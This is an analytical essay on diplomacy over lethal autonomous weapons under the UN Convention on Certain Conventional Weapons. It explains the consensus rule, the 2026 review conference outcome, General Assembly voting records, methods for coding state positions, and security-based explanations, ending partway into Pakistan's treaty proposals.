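# Why middle and small states take the positions they do in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

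## How the talks work and what a state can ask for

Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention need new international law. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Five are great powers, the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other 123 range from middle powers such as Brazil, Turkey and South Korea, which have regional or diplomatic influence, to small states with little military power and few diplomats. Many of the 123 want a treaty, some would prefer guidelines, and others would rather keep talking. Any single party can block a decision, which limits what these states can obtain.

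### What an autonomous weapon is

A close-in weapon system is a radar-guided gun on a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. The crew may have only seconds to react, so the gun has an automatic mode. Once a sailor switches it on, the gun's sensors and software find the missile, track it and fire without anyone aboard picking the target. That fits the usual short definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. (UN documents often add "lethal", hence the abbreviation LAWS.) Yet when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a ban in 2012, they treated such guns as forerunners of the weapons that worried them, according to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac's 2025 history for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

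There is no agreement on whether anyone has used the weapons under discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the laws of war, called them "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Two months later, Swissinfo reported that the ICRC and the UN could not confirm that anyone had used one. Ukrainian forces reportedly fly drones with artificial intelligence on board, but a person may still control the strike, and outsiders have few ways to check.

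The definition will determine which weapons the new rules cover. A wide definition would include guns that navies already rely on, and a very narrow one might leave almost nothing to regulate. Much depends on whose intervention counts. Sari (2026) compares several definitions, including the US Defense Department's, which refers to the operator, and one by the chair of the Geneva talks, which refers to "intervention by a human operating the system". Neither wording settles whether a commander's intervention counts if the commander chose the target hours earlier and is not operating anything when the weapon fires.

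In September 2026 the parties agreed to exclude from their description any weapon for which the people planning or carrying out the attack have fixed the specific target, or specific group of targets, and the timing. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a "specific group" means one the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. So a weapon that an officer assigns to one column of vehicles found by scouts falls outside the description, while one sent to destroy whatever tanks it finds in a valley falls inside, because the system selects the targets within a class.

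### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW, open for signature since 1981, is a framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. It is based on two older rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Armed forces must not attack indiscriminately, and they must not use weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The protocols contain the detailed rules and so far cover five subjects: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

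A protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. It had 111 parties in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. That article also gives the fullest account of the latest conference.

The parties meet once a year and hold a review conference every five years. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work on autonomous weapons. Every party may attend the GGE, which is not a panel of selected specialists despite its name. Other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may also attend. The ICRC submits draft paragraphs and observer states sign joint statements, but only the parties make decisions.

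Diplomats from outside the great powers have chaired the important meetings. Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired the GGE in its early years, and Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired it from 2024 to 2026. A Swiss ambassador presided over the 2026 review conference, and Peru's ambassador chaired the committee that dealt with autonomous weapons. Chairs have real influence because they write the draft that everyone else amends, but they cannot overrule a party.

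The CCW works by consensus. The chair asks whether any party objects to a text, and it passes only if none does. The other parties cannot outvote an objector. A state seldom has to object, because the others know that it could and will usually give up a sentence to keep its support. The drafters also worked on the understanding, printed at the head of the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A sentence that had survived two years of readings could therefore still be changed in the last week. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had used that week to delete important paragraphs and make fundamental changes, according to a machine-made transcript of the preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

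Many states that dislike the results still defend the rule, or at least the forum. South Africa wants a negotiated treaty, but at the preparatory meeting it warned against moving the subject elsewhere, arguing that only the CCW brings together states with different security interests and technological capabilities. South Korea, India and Japan made similar arguments for keeping the major powers in the talks.

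States have ways around a veto. In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, all UN members vote and a majority decides. In October 2026 the committee called by a large majority for the CCW parties to move to negotiations, but such a resolution cannot instruct the CCW. Panama has pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties (at least eighteen) have a conference called on a new protocol. That step does not require consensus, but the conference would still have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, which was by consensus. A group of states could also leave the UN framework and write a treaty among themselves, but it would not include the countries most likely to build the weapons.

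### The options

A government taking a position has to decide what the rules should contain and whether they should be legally binding. Public debate tends to treat these as one question. Blanchard and Goussac, who interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group, found that states weigh many considerations in private, but that the debate misleadingly looks like a single choice for or against a treaty.

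The broadest demand is a full ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic proposed such a ban for fully autonomous weapons. Unless the definition excludes defensive systems such as automated ships' guns, a full ban would require navies to give them up.

The two-tier approach avoids this by prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Support for it has grown steadily, though the phrase covers different proposals. The UN Secretary-General wants to prohibit weapons that work without human control and that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. Using a weapon that meets the second criterion is already unlawful, so a prohibition based on that criterion alone would clarify the law more than change it. The ICRC goes further. Its working paper for the August 2026 session (ICRC, 2026) asked for a ban on any autonomous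 weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It also wanted to limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge or a house becomes a lawful target only through its use or location, which a machine is much less likely to judge well. These restrictions would be new, so a state can say it supports two tiers and still oppose most of what the ICRC wants in them.

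The two-tier approach also leaves the legal form open. Blanchard and Goussac point out that states could use it in a document that only restates existing law. Switzerland has said it aims for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join to comply, but would accept a combination of binding and political commitments.

A third option is to write non-binding rules. The United States has argued for this for years. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the American fear that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving technology in the countries that would actually obey it. By 2026 the US was making a more practical case, that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. Japan told the UN in 2024 that the talks should produce effective rules rather than legally binding provisions,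 and stressed that every country with advanced technology had to take part. This argument has force, because a protocol would not restrain Russia or China if they stayed out of it. Austria replies that without shared law each government will produce its own interpretation, and that the differences between them will weaken humanitarian law.

Finally, a state can hold that no new rules are needed because humanitarian law already covers every weapon. Russia takes this view. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India leaned the same way for now, though more mildly. It welcomed the agreed text, warned against stigmatising new technology and asked for enough time to keep deliberating.

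States can also bargain over the pace of work. Panama, which wants a protocol, said that if the GGE was only going to repeat the discussions of the past ten years, it should meet for no more than five days.

### From expert meetings to agreed elements

The subject reached the CCW in 2013, after a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, urged national moratoriums on "lethal autonomous robotics". Brazil and France suggested that the CCW take it up. The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the GGE, which has worked since 2017.

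Its first substantial product was a list of eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The parties adopted the list without deciding whether it should lead to a treaty, a declaration or nothing further. They agreed on little else of substance for several years afterwards.

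In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE a more definite task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). "Elements" meant the components of a future text, not the text itself. "Instrument" could mean a protocol or a set of guidelines, so governments that disagreed about the outcome could all accept the word. The United States, which did not favour a treaty, wrote in 2024 that the mandate clearly pointed towards producing an instrument. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that the mandate also gave the GGE three years to work for the first time, with a report due at the 2026 review conference.

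In den Bosch turned the states' proposals into a single draft, the "rolling text", and took the GGE through it repeatedly over thirty days of formal meetings. The parties agreed on the elements on the night of 4 September 2026. The text describes the weapons and sets out how states should keep their use lawful. States should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target, duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

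The Dutch chair called the outcome monumental, and the United States praised the description of the weapons and the paragraphs on human judgement and control as real advances. States that wanted a treaty were less enthusiastic. Austria said the outcome was well below the ambition it had expected, and Panama regretted gaps in the protection of victims. The ICRC complained that the GGE had failed to agree on the substance of prohibitions and had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support during the talks but was left out of the final version. The elements therefore show what every party, including Russia and the United States, could accept in September 2026, but they are a poor guide to what most of them wanted.

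### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The elements came before the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. The UN and the ICRC had called the conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The parties had to decide what the GGE should do next, and the main proposals differed widely.

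On 4 November the United States submitted a working paper asking for a non-binding document. It argued that nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new legal limits, and that proper use of autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama responded on 13 November with their own paper. They wanted the GGE to negotiate a protocol and put a draft before the parties within a year. They argued that the negotiation should address the unresolved points, which did not justify another round of discussion. Another proposal in the conference papers would have allowed two years for a draft protocol. 日本時事新聞 lists it without a sponsor, though its terms resemble those of a plan from Peru.

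| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Two-year plan | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 a year |
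| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 a year |

The parties spent much of the week on procedure. Diplomats told Reuters that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings (*'Killer robots'*, The News International, 2026). The parties never adopted the rules or an agenda, and they dropped the opening part of their final declaration. The final document does not name the states that objected. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon; the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The parties spent the last night on a handful of words, and the talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

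The parties endorsed the September elements and gave the GGE two years to turn them into an instrument, again "without prejudging its nature". The word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision. The GGE is to examine how existing humanitarian law applies to the weapons, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report must make a recommendation on the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

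Observers judged the result differently, depending on what they had hoped for. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting as a significant step forward, in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The legal news site Jurist reported that the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

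The change from listing elements to writing an instrument is an advance, and the deadline is much closer to the one treaty supporters wanted than to Washington's. But the adopted mandate provides only 20 days of meetings, while the GGE needed 30 just to agree on the elements. The seven states had asked for 25 days to produce a draft, the two-year plan allowed 30, and even the American timetable allowed 30 before the first version was due.

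The GGE meets next from 1 to 5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September. It must work and adopt its report by consensus, so any one party could stop it from recommending a protocol in 2028. Some observers and former military officials have urged states to consider a process outside the UN framework. Governments such as South Africa's, which ask for a treaty but also defend the current forum, would then have to choose between the two.

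## What counts as a position, and which states hold which

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for a draft resolution that called on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. Within three weeks, at the review conference in Geneva, campaigners counted only 98 states in favour of a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published both figures, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Any explanation of why states support a treaty must first specify which of these groups it covers.

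### From a vote to a draft treaty

A government's position is what it has put on the public record, at a particular date, about what the rules should contain, whether they should be legally binding, or where states should negotiate them. This definition leaves out what ministers think in private and what their armed forces buy, because both might well explain a position. If buying autonomous weapons counted as opposing a treaty, for example, nobody could test whether the buyers oppose one.

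Public acts differ greatly in the burden they place on a state. An act may take staff time, cause a quarrel with an ally, or commit the state to a position that other governments can quote years later.

A vote in the General Assembly is usually the easiest position to take. Other states have written the text, the resolution cannot instruct the CCW, and a yes vote obliges nobody to act. The First Committee adopted 63 drafts in 2025, and delegations requested 160 votes on proposals or parts of them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. With so many votes, a mission with two or three diplomats is unlikely to ask its capital for new instructions on each one.

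A group statement takes about as little effort, because one delegation reads it out and it covers the other members by default. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states, has called for a binding instrument several times since 2018 and did so again in a paper for the November conference. India is a member, yet it voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. A joint statement that states sign individually is better evidence of their positions. In September 2025, 42 states joined one, far fewer than voted for the General Assembly resolution that November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

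A national statement takes more work because somebody in the capital has to approve the wording, but it can still be weak evidence of a state's position. Bolivia called for a ban in April 2015, and that was still its only comment on the subject in 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020).

Sponsoring a text commits a government to specific wording. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists 21 original sponsors, including Austria, Brazil, Kiribati and Sierra Leone, for a draft that 156 states then voted for. Two sponsors, Tonga and Venezuela, do not appear in the committee's roll call, so a missing vote is poor evidence of indifference. The working paper that seven states submitted in November 2026 went further than sponsorship, because it set a deadline and a number of meeting days that other parties could oppose.

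Drafting treaty text is the most demanding way for a state to take a position. The state has to settle definitions and exceptions that a speech can leave vague, and each clause shows what it would give up. Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines started a cross-regional group in 2020 that has drafted such text.

The order is only approximate, because the same act is harder for some governments than for others. Voting yes is easy for Kiribati but harder for a country whose main ally is voting no. Writing a treaty text is routine for a foreign ministry with a disarmament department and close to impossible for one without. A state that hasn't taken the more demanding steps may therefore lack staff, and only evidence from the country itself can show whether it also lacks interest.

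### Great, middle and small

Counting only the Security Council's permanent members as great powers gives a legal definition that is easy to apply. But it groups India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea with the other states, although all four have nuclear weapons and India's armed forces are larger than Britain's or France's.

The line between middle powers and small states is less clear. It does not depend on land area, so Mongolia can count as a small state and a much more compact country as a middle power. Diplomatic weight depends partly on how active a government is, which is one of the things to be explained. If Costa Rica counts as a middle power because it helped to start a treaty group, then the finding that middle powers start treaty groups is circular. Analysts have to judge military strength and the size of the diplomatic service without looking at the country's record on autonomous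 weapons. Even then, Austria is hard to classify because it has modest armed forces but an experienced disarmament service.

### The roll calls, 2023 to 2026

The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its members vote in the First Committee in the autumn and again later in plenary.

The demands in the resolutions have grown since 2023. That year's resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, affirmed that international law applies to them and asked the Secretary-General to collect views. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reported that the Assembly had decided in 2024 to hold informal talks in New York the following year. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". By October 2026 the committee was calling for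 negotiations.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 8: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| Plenary, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 |
| Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 8: Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
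| Plenary, 2025 | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
| Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 9, including China |

The names for 2023 come from *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The United Nations named the three opponents in 2024, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) gives the same totals. The United Nations also has an official roll call for the 2025 committee vote. The 2026 figures come from 日本時事新聞, which names all five opponents but only China among the abstainers. The plenary voted on 22 December in 2023 and on 2 December in 2024. No plenary result for 2026 appears to have been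 reported by 5 December, so the committee vote is the latest available.

Outside the great powers, Belarus is the only state that voted no every time. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey abstained in both 2023 and 2025.

Several other states' voting records also changed. India, Mali and Niger voted no in the 2023 committee and yes in the 2025 committee, while the United Arab Emirates went from abstaining to voting yes. North Korea abstained in 2023 and voted no from 2024 onwards. Israel abstained in 2023 and was voting no by 2025. Syria abstained in 2023 and did not vote in the 2025 committee. Argentina, Burundi, Nicaragua and Poland abstained in the 2025 committee, though none had voted no or abstained in the 2023 committee. Argentina had voted yes in the 2024 plenary. Burundi voted no in the 2025 plenary but was not among the five opponents in October 2026. The United States also began voting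 no in 2025, which matters for the later question of whether its allies followed.

Yes totals are a much less reliable guide to change. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the 166 votes in the 2024 plenary with 152 the year before, and Human Rights Watch called the 166 a record. But yes votes in the committee fell from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024. The five additional yes votes in the 2024 plenary came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. The low 2023 plenary total probably reflects which delegations were present three days before Christmas more than states' views on weapons.

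A more serious problem with using these votes is that they vary so little. In the 2025 committee, 154 of the 164 participating states outside the great powers voted yes. Guessing "yes" for every country would have been right 94 per cent of the time, so correctly predicting Austria's yes vote is almost no evidence for an explanation.

The separate votes on single paragraphs are more useful than the vote on the whole resolution. In 2025 the committee voted 135 to 5, with 13 abstentions, for the third operative paragraph, which mentions future negotiations. Eight states abstained on it but supported the resolution as a whole: India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea. Poland and Nicaragua voted for the paragraph but abstained on the resolution, so their concerns were with other parts of the text. Argentina voted against the paragraph and abstained on the resolution.

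Another fifteen states voted yes on the resolution but cast no vote on the paragraph. Ten of them are African, including Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. Most of the drop from 156 yes votes to 135 therefore comes from states not voting, rather than from governments having doubts about negotiations.

### Why 163 became 98

Membership explains part of the gap between New York and Geneva. The UN has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties, so at least 65 UN members can vote on a resolution about the CCW without having joined it. By coincidence, the gap between 163 and 98 is also 65. Some CCW parties vote yes in New York without wanting a protocol, and some states outside the CCW do want one.

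A count of speeches in Geneva can miss a state that has taken a position. Botswana told the General Assembly in 2018 that machines should not take critical decisions about killing, but in 2020 it was not a party to the CCW and had attended none of the Geneva meetings held since 2014. Burkina Faso had also missed those meetings, even though it was a party.

The wording accounts for more of the gap. The 2026 draft called for negotiations on an instrument, which the parties' own mandates show may be a protocol or a set of guidelines. A government that wants guidelines could therefore vote yes without contradicting its position. The count of 98 is for a legally binding instrument, which is a narrower demand. News reports blur the distinction further. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) describes nearly 100 countries as backing negotiations on a binding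 "ban", though many treaty supporters want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and only regulate the rest.

Campaigners have sometimes read too much into the votes. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* took the 2023 result as evidence that many states wanted to move towards new international law. But that resolution mostly expressed concern and asked for a report, and the United States, which was arguing against a treaty at the time, neither opposed it nor abstained.

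Finally, a state that says nothing in New York can still vote yes, while one that says nothing in Geneva is likely to be left off any list of supporters unless a group has spoken for it. The number of supporters can therefore change greatly depending on how group statements are counted. If every NAM member is credited with the movement's paper, about 120 states support a treaty before Austria, Ireland or New Zealand is added, but that count includes India. If group statements are ignored, a small mission that relies on its group to speak appears to have no view.

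For most purposes, 98 is the better count of governments that support a treaty, and 163 is the better count of those content to let the treaty supporters proceed. Neither figure shows how many would ratify a protocol or accept the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people.

### How researchers code positions

Coding means sorting what governments say into countable categories. Human Rights Watch did this in 2020 for every country that had given its views in a multilateral forum since 2013. It found 97 such countries, about two-thirds of them CCW parties, and listed 30 as having called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

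Fifteen of the 30 were Latin American: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru and Venezuela. Eight were African: Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Namibia, Uganda and Zimbabwe. The others were Austria, China, the Holy See, Iraq, Jordan, Pakistan and the State of Palestine. The list included no Southeast Asian states or NATO members.

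The country entries show how much judgement went into the list. China is included although it wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development. Colombia is included for calling for a treaty to retain human control, which is not obviously the same as a ban. Belgium is left out because its officials had not explicitly proposed new law, although its parliament had endorsed a ban in 2018. Canada is also left out, even though its prime minister had told the foreign minister to promote a ban. These decisions are defensible, but a researcher who treated parliaments or prime ministers as speaking for the state would have produced a different list.

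A list like this also goes out of date, because a call for a ban stays on it until someone notices that the government has changed its mind. Excluding China and the two entries that are not UN members, the list has 27 states that could have voted in the 2025 committee. Twenty-three voted yes, Argentina and Nicaragua abstained, and Bolivia and Venezuela cast no vote. The yes votes were 92 per cent of the 25 cast, slightly below the 94 per cent for all states outside the great powers, so an old call for a ban did not help predict these votes. The list also did not show which states would do the most work later. Of the seven states behind the working paper of November 2026, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand were absent from the 2020 list.

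Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, tracks each state's position on a legally binding instrument. Its monitor can be updated after every meeting, so it can stay current as long as the talks continue. But it gives each country only one label, which hides the difference between a government that would accept a treaty and one that is drafting it. The same label also covers states that want to ban all autonomous weapons aimed at people and states that would only write existing law into a protocol. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty, so ambiguous cases need a second look. This affiliation doesn't make the entries wrong, and readers can check them against the states' statements.

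Another method uses written submissions. The 2023 resolution led to the Secretary-General's 2024 report, for which governments sent in their views. The views of the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry went into an annex. De Silva de Alwis coded these submissions in a 2026 study. Written submissions have a clear advantage over speeches, because all the governments were answering the same request at about the same time and had room to explain what they meant by human control or why they distrusted a treaty.

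The method misses every government that did not send a written submission. States with few diplomats are likely to be under-represented, because a submission needs an official with the time and knowledge to draft it, and the motives of these states are the hardest to discover by other means. Submissions are also public, so a ministry that opposes a treaty because its arms industry wants the sales will probably write about humanitarian law instead.

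In November 2026, the best evidence 日本時事新聞 could offer for Japan's view was still a May 2024 submission, in which Japan preferred effective rules to legally binding ones. The newspaper could not find Japan's statements at the conference in the published documents. Since the submission, the parties had agreed on the elements, and the United States had formally proposed that the GGE write a non-binding document. Either development might have changed Japan's view.

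The best measure of a state's position depends on the question. Roll-call votes cover nearly all states but show little difference between them, whereas papers and draft treaties show clear differences among the few states they cover. Claims about African states as a group should therefore rest on votes and group statements, and claims about why Austria leads should rest on the papers. If a claim holds on one measure but fails on another, it may reflect states' diplomatic capacity rather than their positions.

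### How to test an explanation

Analysts can explain almost any position after the fact. If Poland abstains, they can cite Russia, and if Finland votes yes, they can cite its attachment to international law. Both explanations may be true, but the actual vote doesn't test an explanation that would have fit either outcome.

So the prediction has to come first, and it should name the cause, the states it affects, what they are expected to do and what result would count against it. One prediction that the 2025 paragraph vote can test is that states with a hostile and stronger neighbour will refuse to support negotiations on binding rules more often than other states. "Security threats shape positions" is too vague to test. The comparison with other states is essential because when 94 per cent of countries vote yes, most countries in almost any group will vote yes.

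A single exception refutes a claim about all states, but nearly every serious claim in this field is about a tendency, which one exception can only weaken. Pakistan, which has fought several wars with a larger neighbour, called for a ban and voted for the paragraph on negotiations. A defender of the security explanation can reasonably reply that Pakistan fears India's technology more than it values its own. But this changes the theory, which now predicts that the weaker side in a rivalry will want a treaty. That prediction has to hold in other rivalries before it can be used to defend the original explanation.

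Change over time is better evidence than a single comparison, because a country's geography, size and history stay much the same from one year to the next. They cannot on their own explain why Argentina voted yes in 2024 and abstained in 2025, so something that changed in between must have played a part. But the resolutions changed as well. India's shift from no to yes could mean that it had become more favourable to regulation or that it preferred the later texts, and its abstention on the negotiations paragraph suggests caution about the first explanation. Belgian officials would not explicitly propose new law at first, but Belgium later co-authored a plan for a protocol. That change is harder to attribute to the wording of the resolutions.

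The worst difficulty is that the suspected causes tend to occur together. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained on the negotiations paragraph. All three are on NATO's eastern side, so they have reason both to fear Russia and to stay close to Washington. Japan and South Korea have the same two reasons, but with different neighbours. These five cases cannot show which cause was at work. The informative cases are states that have only one of the causes, or that have both but did not abstain. India abstained although it is not an American ally, and Estonia and Finland voted yes although they are NATO members that border Russia.

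There are also fewer independent cases than there are states, because states in a regional group consult each other, copy each other's language and sometimes share a speech. Of the fifteen Latin American governments on the 2020 list, perhaps only two or three decided independently and the rest followed. If so, they support any theory much less strongly than fifteen separate choices would. To find out, we would need to know which governments moved first, and whether the others had their own reasons or joined because a neighbour asked.

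## Security threats and the wish to have the weapons

A government that expects a war has a reason not to give up a weapon that could help it win. Diplomats seldom say this directly, but India came close in its submission for the 2024 UN General Assembly report, when it asked other governments to acknowledge that states "inhabit differing security realities". Some states with hostile neighbours resist binding rules, but others, including Pakistan, have pressed for a treaty for more than a decade.

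### The argument and its premises

A state with a dangerous neighbour values any military advantage. It expects autonomous weapons to provide one and doubts that its rivals would obey a ban, so it resists binding rules that it fears would restrict only itself. Any of these claims can be wrong for a particular country.

According to Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, governments developing the weapons expect them to spare soldiers' lives, free up manpower, analyse data faster than a person can, and keep working when jamming cuts the radio link. A small army facing a large one has the most to gain. But a threatened government also has reason to want a ban if it concludes that its rival will gain more because it has more money and engineers, or that fast machines on both sides of a border could start a war by accident.

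States have reason to doubt that others would obey rules on autonomous weapons. Software largely determines whether a drone needs a person's approval before it fires, so an inspector could not tell by looking at the drone, and an army could change the setting overnight.

A state may also have reasons other than distrust to refuse a treaty. When two rivals can each choose whether to have the weapons, each would most like to be the only one with them and least like to be the only one without. They may disagree about whether it is better for both to have the weapons or for neither to. A state that expects to lose an arms race should prefer neither, and would sign a treaty if it could check that the other side complied. If it expects to win, it should prefer both and would refuse a treaty even with perfect inspections.

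These two motives should lead governments to ask for different things, since a distrustful government has reason to demand verification that a confident one doesn't need. India and Israel both explained their views at some length in 2024, and neither asked for inspections, though India asked for transparency and confidence-building measures. This is only weak evidence that distrust is not their main reason, because a government that opposes a treaty has little cause to design an inspection system for it.

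Threatened states often also have an economic reason to resist a treaty. Some states make or export autonomous weapons, or hope to, and a treaty could reduce their sales, jobs and research. A threatened state that buys its weapons cares mainly about what it and its enemy may use. An exporter also cares about limits on production and transfer, and is likely to resist them even if it is in a peaceful region. Israel, Turkey and South Korea face threats and also produce these weapons, so their resistance cannot show which motive matters more. Producers in peaceful regions and threatened states with little arms industry are better evidence, because each has mainly one of the two motives.

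### Closeness to conflict

Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, makes the most direct case that geopolitics drives positions. He found that a country's particular geopolitical situation predicted its position better than its membership of the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He was arguing against many analysts' expectation that these countries would unite behind strict limits because richer states would probably use the weapons against them.

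In his account, small states tend to see the weapons as fundamentally dangerous and to call for a strict treaty. India and China want to keep their freedom of action. The middle powers are divided, partly by how far they are from likely battlefields. Brazil and Mexico, which are far from any, have joined the small states' criticism. Turkey, which is close to several, does not support new law and has pointed to ways artificial intelligence could improve decisions in war. Pakistan wants legal restrictions but gives unusual weight to the military balance.

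Hoppenbrouwers relied on public statements, working papers, the 2023 General Assembly vote and one interview, with a Philippine diplomat who had been involved in the 2023 session of the GGE. The diplomat told him that middle powers take more nuanced positions than small states, and that the Non-Aligned Movement had not been very active in the GGE because its members disagreed. The second remark is useful inside information about the movement, but neither is about why Turkey or India took its position.

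With so few cases, the effect of distance from conflict is hard to separate from that of other differences between the countries. Turkey exports armed drones and belongs to NATO, while Brazil and Mexico have long records of supporting disarmament. Hoppenbrouwers also does not measure closeness to conflict, and treats Mexico as distant from it although the Mexican army has been fighting drug cartels for about twenty years.

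He notes that most of the states that voted against or abstained on the 2023 resolution were from the Global South, about ten of the thirteen as he uses the term. But about two-thirds of all UN members belong to the Global South, so a majority would be expected anyway. The list better supports his own thesis, because most of the thirteen were at war or near one, including Israel, Mali, Niger, Russia and Syria. Still, 164 states voted yes, and many of them also had wars at home or next door.

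Hoppenbrouwers suggests that middle-sized states near conflicts, such as those in the Middle East, want to acquire autonomous weapons and so criticise them less. He cites no purchasing records to support this, and Egypt, Iraq and Jordan were on Human Rights Watch's 2020 list of states that had called for a ban.

He predicted that positions in the Global South might gradually shift towards accepting the weapons as the security environment worsened and rivals armed themselves. Two years later, the public record suggests the opposite. In September 2025, 42 states declared the GGE's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. That count covers all regions, not just the Global South, and governments may have been buying the weapons in the meantime. But there is no sign yet that worsening security has led to a general retreat from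 regulation.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan make a good test because they face the same rivalry from opposite sides.

Pakistan called for a ban in 2013, when the subject had only just reached the UN. In its 2024 submission, it explained its military reasoning more openly than most governments do. It argued that a state that can attack without risking its own soldiers will be more willing to use force, and that fighting at machine speed leaves too little time to stop a crisis from escalating. It was especially worried about tense regions with "a history of accidental launch incidents", probably a reference to the missile that India fired into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022. It also warned of targeted killings on foreign territory and costly new arms races.

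The submission set out strict core terms for a new CCW protocol. It would ban weapons that decide on the use of force without human control and whose decisions a user cannot understand, predict and explain. States could use other autonomous weapons only against targets that are military by nature and away from concentrations of civilians. A person would have to be able to intervene at every stage.

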